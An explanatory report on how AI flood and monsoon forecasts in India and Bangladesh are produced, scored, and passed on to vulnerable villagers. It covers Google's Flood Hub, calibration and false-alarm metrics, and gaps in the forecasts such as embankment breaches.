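# Communicating Uncertainty in AI Early Warnings to Vulnerable Populations

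## From an AI forecast to a warning in a village

A flood early warning system consists of the instruments, models, offices and people that turn signs of rising water into advice early enough for someone to act on it. Floods killed more than 45,000 people between 2011 and 2020, most of them in low-income countries, according to *Disseminating Flood Warnings to Increase Disaster Preparedness in India* from J-PAL, a research network that runs randomised trials of anti-poverty programmes. In many of those places, nobody forecast the floods, or the forecast never reached the village.

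Machine learning has quickly changed the forecasting half of that problem. Models trained on past weather and floods now forecast floods on rivers without gauges, flash floods in cities, and the arrival of the monsoon. Getting a usable message to a farmer who cannot read or has no phone is still slow, manual work.

These forecasts are all uncertain, and a good model quantifies the uncertainty, for example as a 40% chance that the river will pass a certain level in the next three days. A family with buffaloes has to either move to higher ground or stay, so a person or a rule must use that probability to decide whether to issue a warning. The decision is usually based on a warning threshold, the forecast probability or water level at which a warning goes out. The warning's usefulness depends heavily on its lead time, the time between the warning and the event.

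### Who forecasts and who warns

The Central Water Commission (CWC), a federal agency, issues the official river-flood forecasts in India, and the Bangladesh Water Development Board (BWDB) issues them in Bangladesh. The two national weather services, the India Meteorological Department and the Bangladesh Meteorological Department, issue official warnings of heavy rain and cyclones. Other officials direct the movement of people and boats. In August 2026, when a flood wave of around three metres threatened to come down the Gandak river from Nepal into the Indian state of Bihar, the state's chief secretary instructed district officials to finish their evacuation and relief arrangements in advance, according to IANS's *Nepal flash flood* (2026).

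Until 2016 the CWC gave at most one day's notice of flood levels, and in 2017 it tried out three-day advisories. According to an announcement carried by PreventionWeb, a UN news site on disaster risk, it then agreed with Google that the CWC would forecast river levels and Google would work out which land would flood. The first trial took place around the city of Patna in Bihar during the 2018 flood season.

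Flood Hub, Google's free public website of flood forecasts, grew out of that pilot. By August 2026 it covered areas in 150 countries where more than two billion people live, with river forecasts up to seven days ahead, according to Hunt (2026), in *Ask a Scientist*. Since 12 March 2026 it has also forecast flash floods in urban areas up to 24 hours ahead. Few sensors record flash floods, so Google's researchers used its language model, Gemini, to extract 2.6 million past floods from more than five million news reports, and trained the new model on those. According to Zlydenko and Cohen (2026), in *Protecting cities with AI-driven flash flood forecasting*, the model works in squares 20 kilometres on a side, and only where more than 100 people live per square kilometre. That cut-off is low for an area described as urban, since Bihar as a whole had about 1,100 people per square kilometre at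 the 2011 census. But there are fewer news reports from the countryside, and Google does not yet offer the flash-flood forecasts as a rural service.

The second deployment is a network of village volunteers in Bihar. Google had been sending flood alerts to Android phones in India since 2018, but too few people in the flood plains owned one, so in 2021 it set up the network with Yuganter, a local charity (IDinsight, *The impact of a flood forecasting tool on socioeconomic outcomes in Bihar*, 2025). The volunteers get the alerts on their own phones and pass them on. They work in panchayats, the elected councils that in this part of Bihar cover two to five villages each. Two economists, Maulik Jagnani and Rohini Pande, are testing the network in a randomised trial (*Experimental Evaluation of a Flood Forecasting Tool*, 2019). They assigned volunteers to 160 panchayats and none to another 159,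 while phone alerts went to both groups. The 319 panchayats hold more than 3.6 million people.

The third example is a forecast of rain that farmers want. In 2025 India's Ministry of Agriculture and Farmers Welfare sent about 38 million farmers AI forecasts of the start of the monsoon, by text message and WhatsApp, up to four weeks ahead. Farmers can lose their seed if they sow before the rains settle in, and they have a shorter season if they sow late. The forecast therefore used a definition of the monsoon's start that allows for the risk of a dry spell after the first showers. The programme's designers compared several open AI models against 60 years of rain-gauge records and sent out a blend of the best. They also ran focus groups with farmers and tested different wordings against each other. Sending the messages cost under half a US cent per farmer, and the whole programme cost about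 2.7 cents per farmer.

These figures come from the Innovation Commission's *Harnessing Artificial Intelligence to Empower Farmers with Weather Information* (2025). The commission's secretariat sits in a University of Chicago laboratory that helped with the programme, so it is not an independent evaluator. It reports that the forecasts showed, three weeks ahead, an unusual pause in the monsoon's northward advance, while the press was announcing early rains. That is a striking success, but one season cannot show how often such forecasts are right.

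### One river forecast, step by step

At 11:45 p.m. on 11 August 2021, Google's system forecast that the Ganges at the Hathidah gauge in Bihar would equal its highest recorded level at 10 p.m. the next day, a lead time of about 22 hours. *Flood forecasting with machine learning models in an operational framework* (Nevo, Morin and colleagues, 2021) describes the steps behind that forecast, and later publications show which steps have changed.

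The chain starts with measurements, which already contain errors. The CWC supplied hourly river levels. In some countries people read the gauges by eye and occasionally misplace the decimal point, and automatic gauges often send faulty values too. Google's software corrects or discards suspicious readings and fills short gaps with a straight line between the neighboring values. Rainfall data came from a NASA satellite product that arrives 12 hours late. The 2021 model worked without rain forecasts because, on a river as large and slow as the Ganges, most of tomorrow's water is already upstream today.

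The model now behind Flood Hub forecasts further ahead and needs weather forecasts. In *Extending Medium-Range Global Flood Forecasts*, Cohen, Amira and colleagues (2026) feed it a year of daily weather for each river basin, along with 92 fixed facts about the basin such as slope, soil and forest cover. Two of its four weather sources cover only the past. The main high-resolution forecast of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts and GraphCast, an AI weather model from Google DeepMind, also cover the coming week. Each contributes one run. Weather centres usually express uncertainty through an ensemble, many runs of a model whose spread indicates how uncertain the forecast is, but none of that spread goes into the river model.

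The river model then has to learn how large the errors in the weather forecasts are likely to be by comparing old forecasts with what the rivers did. Archives of the two weather forecasts go back only to about 2012 and 2016, so for earlier years Cohen and colleagues substituted a reconstruction of the actual weather made after the event. For those years, the model trained on weather data more accurate than any real forecast, which could plausibly make its predictions overconfident several days ahead.

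For each future time step, the river model produces a probability curve over river levels (in the 2021 version) or the day's average flow (in the 2026 version). Both versions are long short-term memory networks, a type of neural network that carries information forward through a sequence of hours or days. The curve is a weighted sum of several peaked, lopsided curves, so it can lean towards high water or have two humps. Training adjusts the network to give as much probability as possible to the levels or flows that rivers actually reached. The chance that the river will exceed a given level or flow is the share of the area under the curve that lies above that value.

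A decision to warn depends on this number, but the next step discards it. Each gauge has a warning level, and in 2021 the system issued an alert if the highest forecast level between now and the end of the forecast period exceeded it. Suppose the warning level is 10 metres. A forecast of 10.1 metres with a wide curve around it may mean a 55% chance of passing that level, and a forecast of 12 metres with a narrow curve may mean 99%. Both trigger the same alert, while a forecast of 9.9 metres, with perhaps a 45% chance, triggers none. The public evaluation of the 2026 model also leaves out the uncertainty, because Cohen and colleagues score only the mean of each curve. It therefore doesn't show whether the curves are calibrated, meaning whether events given a 30% chance happen about 30% of the time.

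Government flood agencies provide the warning levels, which are usually based on past floods, according to Google's *SOS Alerts FAQs*. In 2021, gauges above the warning level appeared in orange on Google's map, and those above the higher danger level appeared in red, as several in Bihar did that night.

The next step is to forecast which land will flood. Google divided the area around each gauge into squares 16 metres wide. For each square, its simpler flood-map model stores the river level at the gauge above which that square floods. These levels were learned from satellite radar images of earlier floods. A second model, the one in use at Hathidah, also uses a map of ground heights and estimates the water's depth. It forecast 533 square kilometres under water, compared with 163 in the dry season.

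This step adds much new uncertainty. Half of the mapped areas had four or fewer past floods to train on, and there were no depth measurements to check the depth maps against. A river at its record level, as forecast for Hathidah, is at the edge of what the model's data covers. Yet the 2021 map marked each square only as wet or dry, and it was based on the single highest forecast level, with no allowance for that level being wrong. For 143 of the 376 gauges in India and Bangladesh, Google could not build a good enough map, and alerts went out without one.

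Google's newer flood-map model provides more information about uncertainty. Slides by Google researcher Gauch in *AI for Global Hydrologic Modeling & Inundation Mapping* show a neural network that gives each map square a probability of being wet. The flash-flood model also produces a probability, for its whole region. These models bring uncertainty back into the warning chain, but villagers benefit only if some part of the message conveys it.

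Google's phone alert mostly doesn't tell people how certain the forecast is. It gives the forecast change in river level and shows a flood map, with depths where Google has them. It goes to phones in the area at risk that have location services switched on, and people can also find it in Google Search and Maps. For its global forecasts, Google sets an accuracy threshold for publishing a forecast and a higher confidence threshold for sending it to phones, but gives no figure for either. The model's confidence can therefore help determine who gets a notification, but the notification doesn't include it. A forecast can also appear on the Flood Hub website without being sent to phones. *India: Google now ready to give public "flood alerts"*, by Sasi in the *Indian Express*, describes a 2018 pilot that used a map with areas of "high", "medium" and "low" risk. These labels give a rough idea of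 uncertainty, but a reader could take "high risk" to mean that flooding is likely, that the water will be deep, or both.

Between 8 July and 10 September 2021, Google sent about 115 million notifications to some 22 million people in the two countries, roughly five each. Where the volunteer network operates, volunteers with smartphones and loudspeakers pass the alerts on. They also go door to door, make calls and send texts. The Indian Red Cross runs a separate network of about 1,100 trained volunteers in Bihar and neighbouring Assam, with control rooms that monitor alerts around the clock and a WhatsApp group for each panchayat. Its *Improving Flood early warning alert system* describes how staff mapped remote hamlets and people without mobile phones beforehand. A volunteer can answer questions, which a notification cannot. But a loudspeaker announcement has room for only a sentence or two,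 and the volunteer knows only what the alert contained, so villagers will not hear that the model gave the flood, for example, a 55% chance.

Households at the end of the chain have their own doubts about whether the water will reach them and how long it will stay. Older sources of warning also compete with the new one. Families in north Bihar have relatives across the border in Nepal who telephone when the rivers rise, which *Notes from the field* (2026), from the Himalayan research centre ICIMOD, calls an informal early warning network. Others watch the river. Jogender Yadav, a villager in Bihar whose home flooded in 2022, received no warning that year. He told researchers, "The river herself tells us when she is coming."

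### Who is vulnerable

Jagnani and Pande, the two economists who run the Bihar trial, tell Yadav's story in *Including vulnerable communities in extreme weather early warning systems*. When the water came, fights broke out in the village over saving crops and animals. Yadav loaded his cattle onto a government barge and headed for higher ground, while his wife stayed on the roof to guard the house. The flood destroyed their whole crop and took a month to recede.

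People who live in the path of the water are exposed, and they are vulnerable if the same flood harms them more than it would harm others and the same warning helps them less. Several factors combine to make people vulnerable in the places where the AI systems operate.

J-PAL puts literacy in Bihar at around 70% in 2018, so roughly three people in ten need someone else to explain a text message or a labelled map. Smartphone use was also low, at about one respondent in five in a 2019 survey of 81 flood-affected villages in the state. Phones have spread since then, so that figure is out of date, but it explains why Google and Yuganter turned to volunteers. Low smartphone use also means that households commonly hear of a flood from neighbours, at second or third hand, by which time any uncertainty expressed in the original message has been lost.

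Google sent its 2021 notifications in nine languages: English, Hindi, Bengali, Gujarati, Marathi, Tamil, Telugu, Kannada and Malayalam. It did not send them in Assamese. It also left out Bhojpuri, Maithili and Magahi, which many people in Bihar speak at home, so even a literate villager there might get an urgent message in a second language.

How much a household can protect after a warning also depends on what it owns. Of the households Jagnani and Pande surveyed in rural Bihar after the 2019 monsoon, 65% reported a smaller harvest, 31% reported damage to the house, and 25% reported losing at least one animal in the months of flooding. Families can move cattle if they have a boat and somewhere to take them, but they cannot move a standing crop, however early the warning comes. Families who suffer these losses draw on savings, mortgage what is left, borrow, or eat less.

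People who receive a flood warning often have nowhere safe to go. According to IDinsight, three-quarters of the people of north Bihar live under recurring threat of flood, so the next village may be no safer. A family that leaves also risks having its house robbed. Even an accurate, timely warning can leave people with only poor choices, and acting on a wrong one can cost them a day's wages or a boat fare they can't afford.

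### Hits, missed events and false alarms

Forecasters measure how often warnings are right by sorting every day (or every place and day) into one of four categories. A day is a hit if a warning went out and the flood came, a missed event if a harmful flood came without a warning, and a false alarm if a warning went out but no flood followed. The fourth category is days with neither a warning nor a flood. The numbers below are invented and cover a single village over 1,000 days.

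| | Flood came | No flood came | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warning | 12 hits | 18 false alarms | 30 |
| No warning | 8 missed events | 962 quiet days | 970 |
| Total | 20 | 980 | 1,000 |

Precision is the share of warnings that were followed by a flood (12 of 30, or 40%). Recall is the share of floods that had a warning (12 of 20, or 60%). The false alarm *ratio* is the share of warnings that were not followed by a flood (18 of 30, or 60%), so it always equals one minus precision. The false alarm *rate* is the share of flood-free days on which a warning went out (18 of 980, or about 1.8%).

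The last two, the false alarm rate and the false alarm ratio, are easy to mix up because both can be abbreviated FAR and both start from the same 18 false alarms. The rate divides them by the 980 days without the event, while the ratio divides them by the 30 warnings issued. An official can therefore truthfully report a false alarm rate of 1.8% for a system whose warnings are wrong 60% of the time. The rate is a natural measure for someone who looks at every day. But villagers don't notice the 962 quiet days. They receive 30 warnings, 18 of them false, so any question about how people respond to warnings has to start from the ratio.

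Precision falls when floods are rarer, even if recall and the false alarm rate stay the same. If the same system, with 60% recall and a 1.8% false alarm rate, were used in a village that floods on only 5 days in 1,000, it would produce 3 hits and about 18 false alarms. Its precision would fall from 40% to about 14%, although it would be no worse at telling flood days from dry ones. The rarity of floods also makes the share of correct days almost useless as a measure. The system in the table is correct on 97.4% of days, but one that never warned anybody would be correct on 98%.

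Counts of hits and false alarms also depend on the size of the area and the completeness of flood records. Google's flash-flood model covers squares of 400 square kilometres. If it predicts a flood and one neighbourhood floods, the whole square counts as a hit, even though people in the dry parts experienced a false alarm. Zlydenko and Cohen checked a sample of the model's apparent false alarms by hand and found that many were real floods missing from the news-based record, so the model's true precision is higher than the raw figure.

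Gaps in the record can also make a system look better than it is. The Indian Red Cross reports that its volunteers delivered over 90 alerts in Bihar and more than 40 in Assam, and that community members and volunteers confirmed every one as accurate. Taken at face value, that is a false alarm ratio of zero, which would be remarkable for any flood forecast, but the people confirming the alerts included those who had delivered them. The result also covers only the top row of the table, the alerts that were issued. Measuring recall would require going back to the same panchayats and listing the floods that came without an alert.

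## What a forecast probability says and when it can be believed

People can later call a flood warning a hit or a false alarm, but they can't judge a single 30% forecast that way. A 30% chance of flooding leaves a 70% chance of no flood, so neither outcome shows that the forecast was wrong. To judge such forecasts, a reader needs to know exactly what event each probability refers to and how often that event followed over a long run of forecasts.

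A probability has a definite meaning only if it comes with an event, an area and a period of time. The area matters a great deal for floods. Suppose there is a 60% chance that some part of a district will flood tomorrow, and that a flood there covers a tenth of the land and is equally likely to hit any part of it. The chance for any one house is then about 6%, so a family that takes the 60% as its own risk will overestimate it tenfold.

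A forecast probability needs a clear definition of the event, the period and the area it covers, as in the monsoon forecasts that India's agriculture ministry sent to 38 million farmers in 2025. Aitken, Masiwal and colleagues (2026) built the forecasting system and describe it in *Designing probabilistic AI monsoon forecasts to inform agricultural decision-making*. They define the start of the monsoon as the first day of the first five-day wet spell that brings as much rain as a typical wet spell in that place, provided that no ten-day dry spell (less than 5 millimetres in total) follows within 30 days. The wet spell must also come after the monsoon has reached Kerala, at India's southern tip, because farmers in focus groups did not regard rain in April or May as the monsoon. Each forecast gives the chance that the monsoon will start in the first, second, third or fourth week from the forecast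 date, or later. It applies to a square of two degrees of latitude by two of longitude, roughly the size of the Indian state of Haryana. Rainfall is averaged over that square, so an individual farm can stay dry in the week when the monsoon starts by this definition.

Farmers may also have a different event in mind from the one being forecast. The India Meteorological Department declares the monsoon's arrival by its own criteria, and the ministry kept sending forecasts for a square until the department had declared the arrival over at least half of it. In seven of the 28 squares that received forecasts in 2025, the rains had already met the researchers' definition before the first message went out. In five more, a message went out one to three days after the rains had started.

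### Calibration, sharpness and skill

A forecast is calibrated if its stated probabilities match how often the event happens. In symbols, for every probability *p* that the forecaster issues,

P(event happens | forecast is *p*) = *p*

Testing whether forecast probabilities can be believed requires many forecasts. Aitken and colleagues sort theirs into ten groups by probability, then compare each group's average forecast with the share of cases in which the rains started.

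A forecaster can be perfectly calibrated while knowing nothing about this year's weather. If the rains have begun in a given week in three years out of ten, a forecast of 30% every year is calibrated, but it doesn't distinguish one year from another. It lacks sharpness, which is how far the probabilities move from the long-run average towards 0% or 100%. Sharpness is useful only if the forecast is also calibrated, since anyone can sharpen a forecast by exaggerating.

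The Brier score, which the American meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, rewards both qualities at once. For *n* forecasts of a yes-or-no event it is

BS = (1/*n*) × Σ (*Y* − *p*)²

where *p* is the forecast probability and *Y* is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A score of 0 is perfect. Skill compares the score with that of a simple baseline:

Skill = 1 − BS / BS of the baseline

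In the invented example below, on the same date each year for ten years, a forecaster estimated the chance that the rains would start within a week. The weather looked promising in five of those years. The rains started within the week in three of the promising years and in none of the others.

| Forecast | In the five promising years | In the five other years | Brier score | Skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
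| Long-run average | 30% | 30% | 0.21 | 0% |
| Calibrated | 60% | 0% | 0.12 | 43% |
| Overconfident | 90% | 0% | 0.165 | 21% |
| Yes or no | 100% | 0% | 0.20 | 5% |

For the calibrated forecast, the three years with rain each contribute (1 − 0.6)² = 0.16, the two promising years without rain each contribute 0.6² = 0.36, and the other five contribute nothing. The total is 1.20, and dividing it by the ten years gives 0.12.

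The forecasts in the last three rows all pick out the same five years, so they rest on the same knowledge. Overstating 60% as 90% halves the skill, and rounding it up to "yes" removes nearly all of it. Aitken and colleagues prove more generally that farmers do at least as well, on average, with a calibrated probability as with a yes-or-no forecast made from it.

They also use two other scores. The ranked probability score gives credit for near misses, so if the rains start in week three, a forecast of week two scores better than a forecast of week one. The area under the curve, or AUC, is the chance that a randomly chosen week in which the rains started had a higher forecast probability than a randomly chosen week in which they didn't. AUC depends only on the order of the forecasts, so the last three rows of the table have the same AUC, and a model can have an excellent AUC even if its probabilities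 are badly exaggerated.

### An overconfident monsoon forecast

NeuralGCM is a Google weather model that combines a physics simulation with neural networks. Aitken and colleagues used an ensemble of 30 runs and took the share of runs in which the monsoon starts in a given week as the model's raw probability for that week. They found these probabilities overconfident when compared with 25 years of rain-gauge records.

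Other AI models have the same fault. Masiwal, Aitken and colleagues (2026), in *Decision-oriented benchmarking to transform AI weather forecast access*, tested six of them on the start of the Indian monsoon. For most forecasts, the probability was higher than how often the rains followed. One likely reason is that all the runs in an ensemble share the flaws of one model, so they can agree and all be wrong.

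Overconfidence is fairly easy to correct with a long archive of past forecasts. Aitken and colleagues fitted a curve that converts each raw probability into a more realistic one. Even after this correction, NeuralGCM did worse on some measures at longer lead times than a much simpler forecast that uses no weather model.

That simpler forecast starts from 124 years of rain-gauge records. The usual baseline in forecast tests is static, meaning it gives a calendar week the same probability every year, regardless of what has happened so far that season. For a square around 18°N, the static baseline on 26 June gives a 9% chance that the rains will start in the coming week. That figure includes the many past years in which the rains had already begun. A farmer whose fields are still dry can rule those years out, and leaving them out raises the chance to 42%. Since 9% is 42% of 21%, the rains are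 still missing on 26 June in only about one year in five. Aitken and colleagues repeat the calculation for every forecast date and call the result the "evolving expectations" model, because it imitates how a farmer's expectations change as the dry days pass.

The 9% is calibrated, because over all years the rains start in that week about 9% of the time. A forecast can therefore pass a calibration test and still be much worse than what a farmer would have worked out alone.

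This does harm when people adopt the forecast probability as their own belief because they assume the forecaster has already allowed for the lack of rain. Suppose a farmer would hire a tractor to prepare her field if the chance of rain within a week were above one in four. Without the forecast, she would estimate the chance at about 42% and hire the tractor. If a government message gives the chance as 9% and she believes it, she waits, and in 42 out of 100 such years the rains come while her field is unprepared. A farmer who knew how to combine the 9% with her own observation would lose nothing, but the message includes no instruction to do so.

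In Proposition 2, Aitken and colleagues state the conditions that rule out this harm. If a forecast is calibrated and already includes everything the farmers believe the forecaster knows, then no farmer is worse off on average for receiving it. A farmer is better off only if it also contains something new to her. A forecast that fails these conditions could hurt farmers, but won't necessarily. The guarantee holds only on average, so a farmer can follow a good forecast and still lose that year's crop. The proof also assumes that one farmer's decision doesn't affect another's income, which may not hold if millions of people act on the same message and all want seed and tractors in the same week.

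Under the proposition, a forecast should be sent only if it beats the evolving-expectations model, not just static history. The AI models alone did not meet this standard more than one week ahead, so the researchers blended them with the rainfall history.

### How the blend works

The blend uses three inputs for each of the next four weeks. The first is the evolving-expectations probability. The second is the heaviest five-day rainfall forecast by NeuralGCM and by AIFS, an AI model from the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts, relative to the amount that counts as a wet spell in that square. The third is the driest ten-day stretch in the same two forecasts.

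A statistical model (a multinomial logistic regression) then learns from past years how much weight to give each input at each lead time. It can give next week's rain forecast much more weight than a forecast for the fourth week. The weight also depends on the time of year, so a forecast of heavy rain raises the probability less early in the year, when wet spells often give way to dry ones, than in late June. The blend needs data from past years because the definition of the monsoon's start includes the 30 days after the first rain. To apply that definition directly two weeks ahead, a weather model would have to forecast 45 days of rainfall, which no current AI model does well.

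Because the regression is fitted to observed outcomes, it corrects the overconfidence. The blended probabilities were well calibrated in 2000–2024, when the researchers tested each year with a model that had not been fitted to it, and again in 1965–1978. One week ahead, the blend's Brier score was about 15% better than the evolving-expectations model's and about 25% better than static history's. The advantage shrank at longer lead times, lasting all four weeks in the recent period but only three in the older one, so the fourth week of the messages has the weakest support. Even a small gain three to four weeks ahead is unusual, because weekly rain forecasts at that range usually have almost no skill.

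The recent scores may somewhat overstate the forecasts' skill, because both AI models had trained on weather from many of the test years and the researchers chose them partly for doing well in earlier tests. Aitken and colleagues acknowledge both problems and expect the effect to be small. The 2025 results avoid these problems because the team uploaded its forecasts to a public archive as it produced them. That year the blend's Brier score was about 20% better than that of static history, compared with 5–10% for 2000–2024 when all four weeks are taken together.

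The larger figure reflects a worse baseline rather than better forecasts. The monsoon reached the Indian mainland on 24 May 2025, eight days early, and then stalled for more than two weeks from 29 May. Static history did badly in such an unusual year, while the blend was about as accurate as usual, so the blend's skill score rose. Masiwal and colleagues found a similar effect between periods. Static history had a ranked probability score of about 0.5 for 2019–2024 and about 0.75 for 2004–2021 (lower is better), so an equally accurate model would look much more skilful in the earlier period. A skill figure therefore means little without the baseline and the years.

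### River floods

The most common score for river models, the Nash–Sutcliffe efficiency (NSE), is also a skill score, but its baseline is weaker than static history. A perfect forecast scores 1, and a forecast no better than predicting the river's average flow every day scores 0. People living along the Ganges can already see in August that the river is above its yearly average. A high NSE therefore shows that a model follows the river's rise and fall, but not that its forecasts are more informative than watching the water or phoning someone upstream.

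The paper that made Google's global river model widely known (Nearing, Cohen and colleagues, 2023; published in *Nature* in 2024) scored the model on floods by return period, up to ten-year floods. A ten-year flood is one that a river reaches once in ten years on average. When the scores were published, the system was already producing forecasts for more than 80 countries.

Li, Razavi and colleagues (2026) rescored the same model with the original code in *When are AI models ready for deployment?* Nearing and colleagues had counted a hit when the modelled and real flows each passed their own ten-year level within two days of each other. They worked out the model's level from its own simulated history, so a model that always ran too low could still get hits. Li and colleagues used the level from real measurements for both flows, required both to pass it on the same day, and added 50-year and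 100-year floods. The figures below are for the model's estimate of the current day's flow, pooled over about 5,000 gauged river basins.

| Size of flood | Precision, original rules | Recall, original rules | Precision, stricter rules | Recall, stricter rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10-year | 32% | 34% | 7% | 6% |
| 50-year | 21% | 21% | 2% | 5% |
| 100-year | 17% | 14% | 1% | 6% |

Li and colleagues conclude that the system could mislead people who rely on it to decide whether to evacuate. Their stricter rules are partly fair, because under the original ones an estimate that the river is flooding today counts as a hit even if the flood came two days ago, when the estimate is too late to help anyone. But the same-day rule is harsh. If the model predicts a flood just after midnight and it arrives just before, the prediction counts as both a false alarm and a missed event. Separate flood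 levels are also useful, because on a river without a gauge the model's own history is the only source of a level. A household's experience probably lies somewhere between the two halves of the table, but neither set of rules tests whether the warning came before the water, which matters most to that household.

Even under the lenient rules, about two in three of the ten-year floods the model forecast were false alarms, and it missed two in three of the real ones. That is a poor record for a message saying that a flood is coming. It would not be a fault in a message giving a one-in-three chance, if the model could reliably distinguish days with a 30% chance of flooding from days with a 5% or 80% chance. These scores can't show whether it can, because they use a single series of forecast flows. Li and colleagues also found that Google's model beat GloFAS, the European Union's global flood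 system, under both sets of rules.

Performance on the largest floods is hard to measure well because there are so few of them. Only about 260 of the basins had a 100-year flood on record. *RiverFormer* (Ozer, Papp and colleagues, 2026) had the same problem when comparing its own model with Google's 2024 forecasts and others at 1,033 gauges, 738 of them in North America. There were 6,718 flood days to score at the lowest flood level (a 1.5-year flood) and 92 at the highest (a 20-year flood). Different models performed best at different levels, and the margins of error grew as the floods got rarer.

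### The model that replaced it

*The next chapter in flood resilience* (Nearing and Cohen, 2026) reports that Flood Hub now runs on a second version of the river model. Cohen and colleagues tested it on 1,223 river basins, using data from 2016 to 2023. Their main result is that, on rivers where the new model had trained on gauge data, its forecast six days ahead is about as good as the old model's estimate for the current day. On rivers without such data, the gain is one day.

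"About as good" here means that a statistical test did not find the new forecasts worse. *The Next-Generation Google Flood Forecasting Model & Community Resources* (Loike, Nearing and Cohen, 2026) describes the progress more modestly, reporting that the new model's seven-day forecast matches the old model's five-day forecast. Seven days ahead, the new model's median NSE is 0.64 on rivers with gauge data. On rivers without gauge data it is 0.48, up from 0.37 for the old model.

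The new model is clearly better at forecasting daily flow, and the gap between well-measured and unmeasured rivers has widened. Much of the improvement comes from adding GraphCast, which also made the flow forecasts smoother than real river flow. AI weather models tend to learn to produce middling forecasts because these avoid large errors, and a smoothed forecast can underestimate a flood's peak.

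Hydrologists raised this in the public review of the paper by Cohen and colleagues. Dai Yamazaki, a referee, pointed out that lower variability may mean that the model underestimates peaks. He also asked whether some rivers that count as measured for the new model had been unmeasured for the old one, which would explain part of the six-day gain. This is quite possible, because the new model trained on almost 16,000 gauges and the old one on 5,680. Oliver Konold and Karsten Schulz of BOKU University in Vienna noted that the paper contains no flood scores, although the 2024 paper did. They and another referee, Wenzhong Li, also asked for the missing test of the probabilities. There is good evidence that Flood Hub's river forecasts have become more accurate, but until someone publishes that test, there is very little evidence on how far to believe their probabilities.

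One outside agency, the Czech Hydrometeorological Institute, has tested the model. Nearing and Cohen report that the model's forecasts were about as good as those of conventional models tuned to local rivers. This partly answers another criticism by Li and colleagues, that Google had compared its model only with a weak global one. But the Czech Republic has dense river measurements, so the result may not carry over to Bihar or much of Africa.

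### Flash floods and the floods nobody reported

Google's flash-flood model estimates the chance of a flash flood in the next 24 hours for each square of 20 by 20 kilometres. Google trained the model on Groundsource, a dataset it built from news reports, so a flash flood counts in training only if a journalist wrote about it.

*Introducing Groundsource* (Zlydenko, Mayo and Cohen, 2026) describes a dataset of floods built from news articles. Software collects articles in 80 languages and translates them into English. Gemini then separates reports of real floods from articles about warnings or policy, works out the date from phrases such as "last Tuesday", and picks out the streets or neighbourhoods, which the software matches to a map. When people checked a sample, 60% of the records had both the place and the time right, and 82% were close enough to be useful, for instance with the right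 district or a date within a day of the flood's peak. Zlydenko, Mayo and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Groundsource*, a conference abstract on a smaller version of the dataset, that it favours recent years, populous places and places with more news coverage.

If newspapers cover only a quarter of the floods in a region, the model's training data will count the other three quarters as days without a flood. The model may then learn to give probabilities that are too low there, and could forecast 5% when the true chance is 20%. The forecast would still look calibrated, because the people checking it would use the same news reports.

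Google measures the model's precision and recall against different lists. For precision, Zlydenko and Cohen count a warning as correct if Groundsource contains a matching flood. For recall, they use the Global Disaster Alert and Coordination System (GDACS), a list of about 10,000 high-impact disasters kept by the United Nations and the European Commission. They publish the results as maps with a colour scale that stops at 50%. They give exact figures for one comparison, the US National Weather Service's flash-flood warnings, which scored 44% precision and 22% recall by the same method. They describe their model's results as similar in many of the countries that floods hit most often.

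Those two numbers can't be combined into a table of hits and misses or averaged into a single score, because they count different floods. The 44% is the share of warnings that were correct, counting floods of any size that reached the news, while the 22% is the share of severe floods on the GDACS list that were correctly warned of. Treating 44 correct warnings out of 100 as 22% of all floods would give a total of 200 floods, which isn't a valid count for either group.

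The comparison with the United States also needs care because the weather service issues warnings for small areas and short periods, which Google had to stretch to 400 square kilometres and 24 hours to match its own model. Similar scores on this test show that flash floods are hard to forecast everywhere, but they don't show that a global model with a daily forecast could replace a local warning issued an hour before a flood.

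Floods missing from the news can lower the measured precision a great deal. If 60 of 100 warnings were followed by a flood but newspapers covered only 40 of those floods, the measured precision would be 40%, and 20 correct warnings would be counted as false alarms. *Continuous Flood Nowcasting in South Asia* (2026) lists 23 floods in Pakistan between June and December 2025, but ReliefWeb, the United Nations' humanitarian information site, had only six of them. A system that warned of all 23 and nothing else would have had a measured precision of 26% when checked against ReliefWeb.

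Google's researchers checked 100 alerts on each continent and found that many supposed false alarms were real floods. The true precision is therefore higher than measured, but they don't say by how much. Such an audit can find only floods that left some trace, so a flood in a poor settlement that nobody wrote about will still count as a false alarm.

The model's accuracy is unknown for many countries. Zlydenko and Cohen leave out countries with fewer than ten floods on the list they use, because a score from so few events would be mostly noise, and they say that many African countries lack records other than Groundsource. A blank on the recall map is therefore no evidence that the model works or fails there. A national agency that wants to know how accurate the forecasts are would have to collect its own list of floods, for example from district relief records, before relying on them.

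### What the probabilities leave out

Every probability described so far is a model's estimate based only on what it includes, and some of the worst floods have causes that the model leaves out.

Most rivers have no gauge records for the model to learn from, and forecasts for those rivers are less accurate. Nobody can directly check their calibration either, because there are no measurements to compare them with. The monsoon forecasters could check theirs because India has more than a century of rain-gauge data. Their blend performed almost as well when its history component had fewer years to learn from, which is encouraging for regions such as East Africa, but they still needed local records to test it.

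Embankments line many rivers in north Bihar, and a breach can flood villages while the river is well below a dangerous level. In August 2008 the Kosi broke through its embankment in Nepal at a flow far smaller than the embankment was designed to withstand, and millions of people in Bihar were in the path of the water. Even a perfect forecast of the river's flow would have shown nothing alarming that day. Google's simpler flood maps are based on past floods, so they also assume that the embankments will behave as they did before.

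Dams cause a similar problem. Google's river model uses the area and volume of the reservoirs in each basin, but it has no input for when an operator will open the gates. The model can learn an operator's usual habits only where a river has a gauge record, and Cohen and colleagues found that the new version had improved less in basins without gauges that have many lakes and reservoirs. Even on a river with a gauge, an emergency release departs from the operator's usual habits.

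The last gap concerns floods bigger than any in the training data. Konold and Schulz cite research showing that networks of the kind Google uses have a built-in upper limit, which can keep their forecasts below the highest flow they trained on. If so, the model may give a record-breaking flood almost no probability even when the signs are clear, and its calibration on ordinary floods would not reveal the problem. Forecasters at the national agencies can sometimes fill such gaps, because they can telephone a dam operator or may know that an embankment is weak. A family that sees only the alert on a phone cannot tell whether anyone has done so.

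## When to warn, and who pays for a false alarm

A family with a trustworthy forecast still has to decide what to do. Moving buffaloes and grain to an embankment takes money and a day's work, and the flood doesn't come after most forecasts. The cost-loss rule, a standard tool in the economics of weather forecasting, compares the cost of acting with the loss it would prevent.

Call the price of acting C. The household pays it whether or not the flood comes. Call L the loss it suffers if it stays put and the flood does come, counting only what it could have saved by acting. If the probability of a flood is *p*, staying put costs *p* × L on average and acting costs C. Acting is therefore the cheaper choice when

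*p* > C / L

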